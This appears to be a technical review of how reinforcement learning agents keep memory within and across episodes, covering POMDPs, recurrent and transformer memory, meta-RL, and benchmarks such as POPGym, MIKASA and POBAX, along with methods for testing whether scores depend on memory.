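# Testing agent memory with meta-reinforcement learning and very long temporal dependencies

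## Background: how an agent remembers within an episode and across episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns information into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. An episode is one run of a task, from a reset of the environment to the end of the run. Training usually aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards within an episode, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

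In many reinforcement learning tasks, the current observation leaves out something the agent needs in order to act well. This condition is called partial observability. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Battleship in which the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so to play sensibly it must remember where it has already fired. The textbook version of the reinforcement learning problem instead assumes that the agent sees everything relevant at every step, as a player of noughts and crosses does.

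The simplest example is the T-Maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. The agent sees a cue, "up" or "down", on the first step only, then walks $L$ steps to the junction and has to turn the way the cue indicated. Tao and colleagues trace the task to work by Bakker in 2001, which used it to test long-term recall in a recurrent network. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant in which the agent sees its position, a flag one step before the junction and a random noise value along the way. None of these depends on the cue. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns 0, so an agent without memory can do no better than chance.

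### The history and the memory state

The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The environment has a state $s_t$ that the agent never sees. Each action moves the environment to a new state, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$ whose probability depends on that state. Since one observation is not enough to predict what comes next, the best policy depends in general on the history of all observations, actions and rewards so far.

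The history gets longer at every step, which makes it an awkward input. Practical agents replace it with a memory state, a summary that they carry from one step to the next and update as they go:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

The policy then chooses the action $a_t$ from $m_t$. Everything turns on what the function $f$ keeps.

Ideally, an agent remembers its belief, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given the history. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the belief is a sufficient summary, so an agent that knows it loses nothing by discarding the history. Bayes' rule updates the belief by carrying the old probabilities forward through the known dynamics of the environment, then reweighting each state by how well it explains the new observation.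 In the corridor, the belief about the cue starts at one half for each possibility, becomes certain on the first step, and then doesn't change, because every later observation is equally likely under either cue. The agent therefore needs to hold exactly one bit until the junction, and no observation along the way repeats it.

Computing the belief requires knowing the environment's probabilities and storing one number for every possible state, which is infeasible in most interesting tasks. So most agents learn $f$ from data, along with the policy, and the learned $f$ can be wrong.

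### Three ways to keep a memory, and their costs

A recurrent network implements the update above directly. It holds a vector of fixed length, the hidden state, and computes a new one from the old one and the latest input, using the same amount of computation at every step. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, put the state of a gated recurrent unit, a common recurrent design, at 3.1 KB per agent, however long the agent has been running. However, the network must select what to store. It has to write the cue into the vector when the cue appears, long before any reward depends on it, and each later update can damage the stored cue.

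A transformer keeps a record of each past step and uses an operation called attention to compare the current step with those records and draw on the ones that match. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) explain in *AMAGO* that the agent therefore no longer has to write information selectively many steps in advance, and recall becomes a retrieval problem. The record of the cue remains available until the agent reaches the junction. But the stored history grows with every step. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a full-history transformer added 6 KB per step, which came to 24.58 MB after 4,000 steps. At ten decisions a second, it would reach about 5 GB after a day. Each decision also has more records to search, so the total computation over a sequence rises with the square of its length. The usual remedy is a sliding window that keeps only the latest records. This limits the memory and computation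 per decision, but it discards the record of the cue whenever the corridor is longer than the window.

External memory is a store outside the network's ordinary activations, which the agent writes to and reads from. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives each layer of a transformer a fixed number of slots, each holding a vector and the time of its last update. The transformer processes the episode in segments. Each layer reads its slots by attention during a segment, then writes to an empty slot at the end, or to the slot that has gone longest without an update if none is empty. When it overwrites a slot, it gives the new content a weight $\lambda$ and the old content $1-\lambda$. After $k$ such overwrites the original content has weight $(1-\lambda)^k$, so with $\lambda = 1/2$ three overwrites leave an eighth of it. The slots take turns, so doubling their number doubles the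 time between overwrites of each slot, which slows forgetting.

A language-model agent (a language model that acts in an environment over many steps) often uses plain text as its external store. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) lists reflections, extracted insights, semantic memories and reusable workflows among the forms of memory in use.

These designs overlap. *Memo* (2025) has a transformer insert summary tokens at regular intervals, which later steps can read instead of the full records. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, using four summary tokens for every 32 steps reduced storage at 4,000 steps to 3.24 MB, though it was still growing. Their own design keeps 32 recent steps in full and rewrites a single fixed-size summary whenever that buffer fills, so storage stays at 249.9 KB. It behaves like a transformer over the last few steps and like a recurrent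 network over everything before them. It therefore shares the recurrent network's problem that the summary must retain a fact through every rewrite until the agent needs it.

### Memory that survives the reset

In the corridor with a cue, the agent needs to remember the cue only within one episode. Memory across episodes becomes useful if there is no cue and the reward is in the same arm in every episode. An agent that forgets everything at each reset then chooses the right arm half the time, and collects $n/2$ on average over $n$ episodes. An agent that remembers how its first episode ended chooses correctly from the second episode on, and collects $n - 1/2$ on average. It has learned the task without any change to its weights. Improvement that comes from what the agent holds in its memory or context is called in-context learning.

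Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns a new one quickly from its own experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes an inner loop that adapts to one task, nested in an outer loop that improves the inner loop across tasks. Each unit of training, called a trial, consists of several consecutive episodes of the same hidden task, and the agent keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

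The clearest example is RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which combines a recurrent network with an off-the-shelf training algorithm. Each trial begins with a task drawn at random from a distribution and the network's hidden state at its starting value. At each step the network receives the current observation, the previous action, the reward that action earned and a flag that marks the end of an episode. When an episode ends, the environment resets, but the hidden state carries over until the trial ends. It then returns to its starting value for a new task. Without the reward as an input, for example, an agent in the corridor without a cue could not find out that the arm it chose was empty.

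Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the reward of the whole trial. For $H$ episodes of $T$ steps, Beck and colleagues write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

where $M$ is a task and $p(M)$ the distribution of tasks. The upper limit of the sum does most of the work here. If it stopped at $T$, an action that revealed something useful for the next episode would earn nothing for doing so. Because the sum runs over the trial, a detour in the first episode can pay for itself in the second. In a variant that Beck and colleagues also give, the first few episodes do not count at all, and the agent can explore them as recklessly as it likes.

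Learning in this set-up happens at two speeds. The weights change slowly, over many trials, and store what the tasks have in common, such as how to move down a corridor and that the agent should try the other arm if one is empty. The hidden state changes at every step and stores what is specific to the current task. Duan and colleagues called the weight changes "slow" reinforcement learning and the hidden-state changes "fast", hence the name RL². At test time the weights are frozen, so only the fast learning continues.

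In their 2016 maze experiment, the agent navigated by sight to a target in a small random maze, and played each maze twice with the layout and target unchanged. In the best training run, the average successful path in new mazes took 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second path was no longer than the first. The agent was evidently using what it had found in the first episode, but not reliably, because it occasionally lost track of the target and searched all over again. Further episodes did not help. When Duan and colleagues let it play up to five, the average paths in episodes three to five took 42.6 to 43.9 steps, slightly more than in the second, which was the last episode it had trained on.

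A failure like that could mean that the memory is too small, or that training never taught the network to use it. Duan and colleagues separated these explanations in another experiment, using a bandit problem, where the agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. With 50 options and 500 choices, RL² collected 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The memory was therefore large enough for the task, and the shortfall came from the slow learning.

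Beck and colleagues point out that meta-RL is a POMDP. The hidden state is the task's identity together with the agent's situation in it, and one long episode of this POMDP is a whole trial. So once the observation includes the reward and the reset flag, the same update, $m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$, covers memory both within and across episodes. Grigsby and colleagues build on this and train one transformer agent for both.

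Any of the memory families can carry information across the episodes of a trial. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies RL² to a language model, with a transcript in place of the hidden state. When the environment resets, the text of all earlier episodes stays in the model's context. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) note in *METTA* that the compute required therefore rises with both the length and the number of episodes. Their agent keeps a compact summary of each past episode. For the current episode, its memory is a small model whose parameters take a gradient step at every input. This slightly blurs the distinction between weights and memory, but their roles remain separate because these fast parameters start afresh in each episode, while the slow ones carry over from training.

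### Context length, correlation horizon and the meaning of "long-term"

Researchers often call a memory "long-term" when it spans a few hundred steps and "short-term" when it spans a few. Cherepanov and colleagues object that these labels don't depend on the agent, and they instead classify memory by comparing two numbers.

The agent's context length $K$ is the number of most recent steps, including the current one, that it can read directly when it chooses an action. For a transformer, $K$ is the length of the attention window. For a recurrent network, $K$ is 1, because the network reads only the current step directly and has access to earlier steps only through its hidden state.

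The other describes the task. The correlation horizon $\xi$ is the number of steps between an event and the decision that depends on it:

$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$$

Here $t_e$ is the step when the event begins, $\Delta t$ is the number of steps it continues after that, and $t_r$ is the step when the agent has to use it. In the corridor, the cue appears only at step 0, so $t_e = 0$ and $\Delta t = 0$. The agent turns at step $L$, which gives a horizon of $\xi = L + 1$, or 22 for a corridor of 21 steps. If the cue stayed visible for five steps, $\Delta t$ would be 4 and the horizon would shrink to 18, because the count starts from the last step when the agent could see the cue.

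A decision requires short-term memory when $\xi \le K$ and long-term memory when $\xi > K$. In the 21-step corridor, a transformer with a window of 22 still has the cue in its window at the junction, as the oldest entry. If the window is 14, the cue drops out at step 14, seven steps before the turn, and the agent can succeed only if something other than the window has carried the cue forward. The same corridor therefore tests short-term memory in the first agent and long-term memory in the second.

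Under this definition, even a fact from the previous step counts as long-term for a recurrent network, which has $K = 1$, while a transformer with a window of 4,000 steps can bridge a delay of 3,000 steps with short-term memory alone. "Long-term" therefore describes where the information has to come from, and is a poor indicator of how hard it is to keep. A large enough window turns any fixed delay into a short-term problem, with the drawbacks given above.

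The same calculation works across resets if a trial is treated as a single sequence, as in RL². In the corridor without a cue, with $L = 21$, each episode takes 22 steps. The agent finds out at step 21 whether its arm held the reward and next has to choose at step 43, so $\xi = 43 - 21 + 1 = 23$. The window of 22 that was just long enough for the cue now covers exactly one episode, which is one step too short to include the previous episode's outcome. Later episodes need not lengthen the dependency, because the agent sees whether the reward is there each time it reaches an arm, and the count restarts from that step. The cue in the original corridor, by contrast, appears only once.

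## What benchmarks with short episodes measure and what they leave out

The corridor tests whether an agent can remember one fact across one delay. To compare memory designs more broadly, researchers train them on collections of tasks whose episodes last from a few dozen steps to about a thousand. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) built POPGym, the standard collection, because most earlier memory tests were mazes, often in 3D, which are slow to simulate and exercise only one use of memory.

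POPGym has 15 environments, each with at least three levels of difficulty and randomly generated layouts. They include card and board games, mazes, a bandit problem and control tasks such as balancing a pole without readings of its position. The total reward for an episode lies between −1 and 1.

In Repeat Previous, the agent sees one of four values at each step and must output the value from $k$ steps earlier. It therefore has to remember the last $k$ values, adding the newest and dropping the oldest at every step. The delay $k$ is 4 steps at the easy level, 32 at medium and 64 at hard.

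In Autoencode, the agent sees a shuffled deck one card per step and then has to play the sequence back. Morad and colleagues describe the playback as in order, but the correlation horizons that Cherepanov and colleagues list for the easy level (2, 4 and so on up to 104) fit a 52-card deck played back in reverse. The last card is due one step after it appears, so $\xi = 2$, and the first card is due at the end, so $\xi = 104$. If the agent played the cards back in their original order, every card would have a horizon of 53.

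In Concentration, also known as Pairs, the cards lie face down. The agent turns over two at a time and earns a reward if they match. It does better if it remembers what the earlier cards showed and where they lay.

### The 2023 comparison

Morad and colleagues compared 13 network designs, including two controls with no memory. One control receives only the current observation, and the other also receives the step number. The rest include recurrent networks, networks that process a short window of recent steps, simplified transformers with a fixed-size memory, and a network with an external store. All used the same training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and could carry 256 numbers from step to step. Morad and colleagues ran each design three times on each of three levels of every environment, for a total of 1,755 runs, usually of 15 million steps each. No episode could exceed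 1,024 steps. The score for a run was its average episode reward in the best round of training.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) had the highest average score over all environments, at 0.349. Two other recurrent networks followed at 0.259 and 0.255, and the plain memoryless network scored 0.067.

That memoryless network nevertheless won almost all of the maze tasks. In the hardest version of a maze that the agent has to explore completely, it scored 0.858, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another common recurrent design, scored −0.206. Morad and colleagues point out that an agent can cover a simple maze without memory by following the wall. If the maze contains loops, a learned policy's occasional random moves can get the agent out of them. So an agent can see only part of its world and still need little memory. Excluding the mazes, the GRU still led at 0.326, and the memoryless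 network dropped to −0.010.

The ranking also differed from the one in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. There, several of the newer designs had beaten GRUs and LSTMs by a wide margin. One of them, a state-space model called S4D that updates its memory by a linear rule, had solved a task with sequences of 16,000 steps. In POPGym it often crashed during training and came last, with a score of −0.180. Morad and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. They also used the same settings for every design, chosen by trial and error on two of the easier diagnostic tasks, so the scores may be well below what each design could reach with its own tuning.

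A comparison of this size is feasible only because the tasks are short and the observations small. Many of the models finish training in under two hours on one consumer graphics card, and a laptop can simulate over 100,000 steps of Repeat Previous per second. Morad and colleagues cite 3D benchmarks that take hundreds of billions of steps and several weeks to train a single agent. For this reason, researchers still use POPGym as a quick check. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) trained agents for only 5 million steps on five POPGym tasks, which was enough to show that two recurrent agents each beat a memoryless one on four of the tasks.

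### What later results changed

In the 2023 comparison, all 13 memory designs failed on Autoencode. They earned nearly the same reward, so Morad and colleagues suspected that the training algorithm, PPO, was the cause. *Stable Hadamard Memory* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) kept PPO and changed the memory. Its agent stores a matrix. At each step, the agent multiplies every entry by a separate factor between 0 and 2, computed from the current input, and then adds new content. This lets the agent erase some entries while strengthening others. It scored 0.495 on the easy level of Autoencode, so PPO alone cannot explain the earlier failure at that level.

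| Task and level | Memoryless, 2023 | GRU, 2023 | Best of the 13, 2023 | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Previous, easy | −0.320 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Repeat Previous, medium | −0.486 | −0.315 | 0.789 | 0.482 |
| Repeat Previous, hard | −0.486 | −0.428 | 0.191 | −0.194 |
| Autoencode, easy | −0.470 | −0.283 | −0.283 | 0.495 |
| Autoencode, medium | −0.482 | −0.425 | −0.420 | −0.288 |
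| Autoencode, hard | −0.488 | −0.456 | −0.448 | −0.439 |
| Concentration, easy | −0.050 | −0.039 | 0.253 | −0.019 |
| Concentration, medium | −0.178 | −0.189 | −0.157 | −0.210 |
| Concentration, hard | −0.833 | −0.829 | −0.828 | −0.833 |

The comparison is rough because Le and colleagues report rewards at the end of training instead of in the best round, and because their matrix holds 16,384 numbers, 64 times the 2023 limit. They found that larger matrices generally did better. Even so, an older design, the Legendre memory unit, beat their design on medium and hard Repeat Previous. It summarises a sliding window of 64 steps, about as far back as the hard level reaches. On medium and hard Concentration, no design did noticeably better than the memoryless network.

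The GRU has also lost its lead in some comparisons. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, used a different training algorithm on 18 POPGym settings. The linear recurrent unit (LRU), a relative of S4D, which came last in 2023, averaged 0.458, and the GRU about 0.44. They then froze the recurrent part of each network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The frozen LRU scored 0.464, as good as the trained one, and the frozen GRU kept 89% of its score. In these settings, then, the agent hardly needs to learn what to write into its memory, because a random recurrent network keeps enough of the recent past for the trained layers to use.

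In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also found that the LRU performed best overall, on a new set of tasks with images as observations. They warn that the ranking would probably change with other implementations or settings, and that reward alone is a confounded measure of memory. Each of their tasks also has a fully observable version. Two designs had almost the same average reward on the partially observable versions, 0.469 and 0.471, but hiding part of the state reduced the first design's reward by 0.090 less than the second's. The first apparently had the better memory, but lost the advantage because adding that memory made the agent perform worse even when it could see everything.

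The GRU has continued to do well elsewhere. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), agents with a GRU outperformed agents with a transformer or an S4 memory when each memory could hold 1,024 numbers. Later results have therefore supported POPGym's ranking of memory models less consistently than its broader finding that success in supervised learning is a poor guide to success in reinforcement learning.

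### MIKASA and its robot tasks

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025), in *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, introduced MIKASA, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. One part, MIKASA-Base, puts existing memory tasks behind a common interface. The other, MIKASA-Robo, has 32 new tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table, with time limits of 60 to 180 steps. The tasks cover four kinds of memory:

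- object memory, such as which cup hides a ball
- spatial memory, such as where a cube stood before the robot moved it
- sequential memory, such as the order in which coloured cubes appeared
- memory capacity, such as the colours of several cubes at once

In the RememberColor task, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps. The cube disappears for five steps, then three, five or nine cubes of different colours appear, and the robot has to pick the one with the original colour. In the notation introduced earlier, the cue starts at $t_e = 0$ and lasts $\Delta t = 4$ further steps, and the robot can first choose at $t_r = 10$. This gives a correlation horizon of only $10 - 0 - 4 + 1 = 7$, though the robot must remember the colour until it reaches the right cube.

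The task is hard even though the delay is short. When Cherepanov and colleagues gave a memoryless agent the complete state of the simulation, including the answer, it learned all 32 tasks, so the arm can physically do them. With camera images instead, an LSTM agent beat a memoryless one at three colours, but both agents' success rates fell to nearly zero at five and nine. Those agents received frequent rewards for progress, and when the only reward came at the end, both failed even with three colours. Five methods that learn from recorded demonstrations also failed most of the 32 tasks, and none solved the ones that require high memory capacity or memory for order.

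Models may also be able to score above chance on the benchmark without using memory. Cherepanov and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One of them, OpenVLA, chose correctly among three colours 59% of the time when it planned eight movements at once and 21% when it planned four, where chance is 33%. The researchers suggest that the longer plan let the robot commit to a movement while it could still see the cue. This no longer worked with nine colours, where success fell to 6%. Models with an explicit memory have since done better. *MemoryVLA* (2025) improved on the previous best result by an average of 11.8% over five of the tasks, and by 41% on the one with the ball under a cup.

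MIKASA-Robo covers dependencies within single episodes. Cherepanov and colleagues write that its tasks "do not capture higher-level processes such as meta-RL", which would involve reasoning over distributions of tasks. They also list as unexplored the interference between stored memories, and overwriting or forgetting when memory is limited.

### How far back the tasks reach

Episode length is a poor measure of how long an agent must remember information. As *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026) notes, a long sequence of actions needs no memory if each result makes the next action obvious. The correlation horizon is a better measure. The classification paper by Cherepanov and colleagues gives it for widely used tasks. Here $L$ is the length of the corridor and $T$ is the length of the episode.

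| Task | What the agent must recall | Smallest $\xi$ | Largest $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze | a cue at the start | $L+1$ | $L+1$ |
| Minigrid-Memory, fixed length | a cue at the start | $L+1$ | $L+1$ |
| Minigrid-Memory, variable length | a cue at the start | 7 | $L+1$ |
| Repeat Previous, easy / medium / hard | an earlier value | 5 / 33 / 65 | 5 / 33 / 65 |
| Autoencode, easy / medium / hard | a sequence of cards | 2 | 104 / 208 / 312 |
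| Memory Cards | positions of matching cards | 2 | $T$ |
| Mystery Path, finite | an invisible path | 8 | 26 |
| Mortar Mayhem, finite | a series of commands | 38 | 218 |
| ViZDoom-Two-Colors | a colour in a 3D room | 2 | 2,055 |
| Memory Maze, 9×9 | places in a 3D maze | 28 | 1,000 |
| Memory Maze, 15×15 | places in a 3D maze | 45 | 4,000 |

In the largest Memory Maze, a transformer with a context of 44 steps has to remember every relevant fact after it leaves the window, while one with a context of 4,000 steps can look everything up. With a context length in between, the transformer can look up some facts but has to remember others, and the average score doesn't show which recalls succeeded.

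The same problem arises whenever a task tests recall over a wide range of horizons. In Easy Autoencode, some recalls span 2 steps and others span 104, so an agent can earn part of the reward by remembering only the last few cards. Repeat Previous and the fixed corridor are simple tests with a single horizon, which makes a failure much easier to interpret and allows experiments that vary the context relative to the horizon.

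*MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) expands the robot benchmark to 90 tasks, with step limits from 25 to 2,160, and makes a similar measurement. Its "information gap", which could be measured for 70 of the tasks, is the time from a cue's last appearance to the start of the phase in which the robot must act on it. The gap was zero in 15 tasks because the robot may act as soon as the cue vanishes, though it may still need to remember the cue while it moves. On tasks with a fixed set of choices, a current robot model that sees only the present images succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts, and guessing would give about 35, so even tasks with short gaps can require memory.

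### Four possible gaps

Short episodes might not require an agent to remember events that no longer fit in its context, keep information across a reset, store much information, or choose what to find out. The benchmarks differ on all of these requirements except the reset.

Whether an episode fits in the context depends on the agent. A transformer that reads its last 1,024 steps can fit any POPGym episode in its context. The record would take up about 6 MB at the 6 KB per step of the full-history transformer described earlier. None of the 13 designs in 2023 worked this way. Morad and colleagues limited the size of the memory on purpose, arguing that an agent cannot store everything once episodes last for hours or days. Their tasks tested compression in those agents but would not test it in the transformer. Robot models often have far shorter windows. The widest fixed window in the survey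 by Cherepanov and colleagues was 16 frames, and 28 of the 70 measured tasks in MIKASA-Robo-VLA hide the cue for longer than that. Those 28 tasks therefore test these models on memory beyond the context window, even though they last minutes at most.

The usual training code prevents an agent from carrying any memory across a reset. In the frozen-network experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, a flag marks the first step of each episode, and the program then sets the hidden state back to its starting value. An agent can therefore score perfectly on POPGym or MIKASA-Robo even if it can't use anything from one episode in the next. Concentration deals a new layout for every game, so it doesn't test whether an agent would match pairs faster in a second game with the same layout.

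POPGym's bandit problem comes closest to an exception. The reward probabilities change with every episode, so the agent has to learn them again each time, as in RL². But the agent never returns to a starting point, and it has no long sequence of actions to improve on a second attempt.

Short tests differ widely in how much an agent must store. The corridor requires one bit, and a choice among nine colours about 3.2 bits. Hard Repeat Previous requires 64 values at two bits each, or 128 bits, and the agent has to replace part of that at every step. The agents did worst on tasks like this, which require more than a single fact. Still, the length of the episode limits how much there is to store. Even 1,024 steps of Repeat Previous contain only 256 bytes of values, while the 256 numbers in the GRU's memory take up 1,024 bytes at the usual 32 bits each. The GRU had room for the entire episode and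 still scored −0.428 at the hard level, little better than the memoryless network, so it evidently failed to learn to use its memory. Tests like this provide very little evidence about what an agent does when its memory is full.

Many short tests also give the agent all the information it needs. Repeat Previous and Autoencode present their values whatever the agent does, and some tasks in MIKASA-Robo-VLA freeze the robot while the cue is visible so it can't miss the cue. In other tasks, the agent must gather information through its own actions. In POPGym's version of Minesweeper, each move reveals the number of mines next to one square, and the agent must remember the numbers it has uncovered. The GRU scored 0.693 at the easy level, against 0.251 for the memoryless network, so memory clearly helped. Concentration also requires the agent to gather information, but the scores at its higher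 levels are too close to those of the memoryless network to show whether the agents turned over the wrong cards or forgot the right ones.

Even in these games, the agent has no reason to explore for the sake of a later episode. In Concentration, turning over a card just to see it can help the agent only during that game.

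## How to tell whether a score depends on memory

An agent can score well on a memory task without remembering anything for long, sometimes because the current observation contains more information than it seems to. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has many rooms and shows one at a time, but Morad and colleagues point out that the screen also displays the player's score and inventory, which record much of what happened in the other rooms. An agent can also keep information outside its memory. Cherepanov and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deverett and colleagues in which an agent learned to track time through patterns in its own actions.

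A longer episode doesn't rule this out. If the cue in the corridor reappeared every 10 steps, the correlation horizon would never exceed 10, however long the corridor was.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks in which several agents cooperate and each sees only part of the situation. They trained pairs of agents, one recurrent and one memoryless, with the same algorithm and random seed. The recurrent agent reliably scored higher in only 43% of the scenarios, but the history influenced the actions of every trained policy. An agent may therefore use its memory on a task that it could do equally well without one, so a test has to establish separately whether the past affects the agent's actions and whether the agent needs memory to do well.

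### Setting the context length against the correlation horizon

Cherepanov and colleagues built a test procedure based on the context length $K$ and the correlation horizon $\xi$. It uses event-recall pairs, each made up of an event and a later decision that depends on it.

1. List the event-recall pairs in the task. If there are none, the task can't test memory.
2. Calculate $\xi$ for each pair and find the smallest. One less than this is the context memory border, $\overline{K} = \min \xi - 1$.
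3. To test long-term memory, set $K$ no higher than $\overline{K}$, so that every event has left the agent's context by the time it matters. To test short-term memory alone, set $K$ at least as high as the largest $\xi$.
4. Run the agent and compare the results.

Between these two settings, the score reflects both kinds of memory. The long-term test also makes sense only if the agent has a mechanism, such as a hidden state, that can in principle carry information past its context and across $\xi$ steps, since an agent without one is bound to fail.

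The 21-step corridor has one pair, the cue and the turn. Its horizon is 22, as calculated earlier, so $\overline{K} = 21$. A window of 21 steps is short enough in theory, but Cherepanov and colleagues recommend a smaller one because it shows the effect of the memory mechanism more clearly. A transformer that succeeds at $K = 22$ and fails at $K = 14$ was relying on its window, while one that succeeds at both lengths is probably using long-term memory. Failure at both is hard to interpret, because the agent may never have learned to walk down the corridor.

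The researchers ran this comparison in MiniGrid-Memory, a grid version of the corridor. The agent sees a 3×3 area around itself. It has to look at an object in a small room, walk to a junction, and turn towards the matching object. The researchers trained SAC-GPT-2, a transformer agent, with $K = 22$ and $K = 14$. When the corridor varied in length, with horizons from 7 to 22, the agent often succeeded at both settings and appeared to have a good memory. When every corridor was full length, the agent with $K = 14$ failed.

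The mixed corridors hid this failure because many of them were short enough for the window. If all 16 horizons from 7 to 22 were equally common, an agent with $K = 14$ could read the cue in half the corridors and guess in the rest, and would succeed 75% of the time with no long-term memory. Two other transformer agents also did well in the T-Maze and in POPGym's Autoencode and Repeat Previous when $\xi \le K$, but their performance dropped sharply when $\xi > K$.

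A recurrent network always has $K = 1$, so the experimenter has to change the delay instead. Cherepanov and colleagues did this with two agents that learn from recorded behaviour: an LSTM trained by imitation and a Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past steps and a target reward. They trained both on T-Mazes of one length and tested them on other lengths. The transformer's context was exactly as long as a training episode. It succeeded only in corridors up to the training length, whereas the LSTM could still use the cue in much longer ones.

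A test at the training length alone would have favoured the transformer. Both agents did well when they trained on corridors of up to 150 steps. At 300 steps the transformer scored 100% and the LSTM 87%, and at 600 and 900 the LSTM's score collapsed while the transformer still did well. So the LSTM could carry a cue beyond its training range, but only if the training corridors were short enough for it to learn the task. The transformer could learn from longer corridors, but it needed the cue to stay in its window.

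The procedure works best when a task has few pairs and the experimenter can list them. In Battleship, every earlier shot may affect the next one, so the smallest horizon is 2 and the border is 1. A transformer therefore gets only the current step as input. The procedure still identifies a long-term memory test, but it can't show whether the agent remembers the last three shots or the last thirty.

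### Baselines with less and more information

Another approach is to measure how much an agent's score improves when it is given information it would otherwise have to remember. Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents do better with more information about the state, with other factors held roughly equal. They built a benchmark, POBAX, from tasks that meet this condition. The gap between scores with and without the extra information shows how much memory could help, and an agent that remembers well should be able to close some or all of it.

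In their version of Battleship, four ships lie hidden on a 10×10 grid. The agent can receive three levels of information:

- whether its last shot hit
- a grid of all its hits and misses so far
- the same grid with the ships' positions

An agent without memory that receives the first level sets the floor. The grid of hits and misses acts as a perfect memory because it contains everything the game has revealed, so an agent with a good memory of its own should be able to score as well without it. An agent that knows the ships' positions can score higher still, but memory generally isn't enough to match that score, because an agent can't remember the position of a ship it hasn't found.

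We can roughly calculate these levels from the rules. The ships occupy 14 squares, each shot subtracts 1 point, and sinking every ship adds 100. An agent that knows the positions needs 14 shots and scores 86. The program blocks repeat shots, so an agent that fires at random needs about 94 shots on average and scores about 6. Most of this 80-point gap doesn't measure memory alone, because even a player with perfect memory has to search for the ships. Tao and colleagues therefore set their ceiling at the average score of a policy that makes the best use of the hits and misses so far.

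Many popular tasks fail this test. In masked control, a simulated robot has to run or walk while the program hides either the positions or the velocities of its joints. A memoryless agent that sees the full state ought to beat a recurrent agent that sees only half of it. Tao and colleagues found that more often than not the recurrent agent did better, for example with the position-only versions of two simulated robots, Ant and Walker. They kept only two of these tasks in POBAX, the velocity-only versions of Walker and HalfCheetah. Even where masking creates a gap, the task may not need long memory, because an agent that sees positions can work out velocities from the last few steps.

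The reversed results are possible because the comparison changed two things at once: the information and the network. Wang and colleagues separate them in POPGym Arcade, whose tasks come in fully and partially observable versions. Let $J$ be the average total reward, $\pi$ a policy, $f$ a memory, $\mathcal{M}$ the fully observable version and $\mathcal{P}$ the partially observable one. They define

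$$\text{Gap} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal{M}) - J(f,\pi,\mathcal{P}), \qquad \text{Bias} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal{M}) - J(\pi,\mathcal{M}).$$

The Gap is what the agent with memory loses when part of the state is hidden. The Bias is what adding the memory does to the score when nothing is hidden and the agent has no need to remember. Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$J(f,\pi,\mathcal{P}) - J(\pi,\mathcal{M}) = \text{Bias} - \text{Gap},$$

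which is the comparison from the masked control tasks. The recurrent agent came out ahead there, so the Bias must have been larger than the Gap. Unless hiding information somehow helped, the recurrent network improved performance for a reason other than recall. In POPGym Arcade the average Bias was negative for every memory design. Adding layers beyond a point tended to make it worse, while a larger memory state tended to reduce the Gap.

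Training settings can also create or hide a gap. Tao and colleagues found that wider networks improved results on velocity-only Walker, and that 256 parallel copies of a maze generally worked better than 64 for the same total number of steps. The POPGym results had suggested that memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues found otherwise, and attribute the disagreement to differences in tuning and test methods. Memory improvability therefore depends on both the task and how agents are trained on it. The agent with more information may have trained badly, so a missing gap doesn't prove that the task needs no memory.

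In POBAX, three memory methods beat the memoryless agent but fell short of the agent with more information. This is good evidence that memory helped, but not that training taught the agents what to store. The frozen networks of Wang and colleagues never learn what to store, so they are also a useful baseline. In MemoryChain, the agent sees one bit on the first step, then only zeros, and has to report the bit at the end. A trained GRU and a frozen one both succeeded every time with delays of up to 128 steps. The trained LRU reached 512 steps and the frozen one 256.

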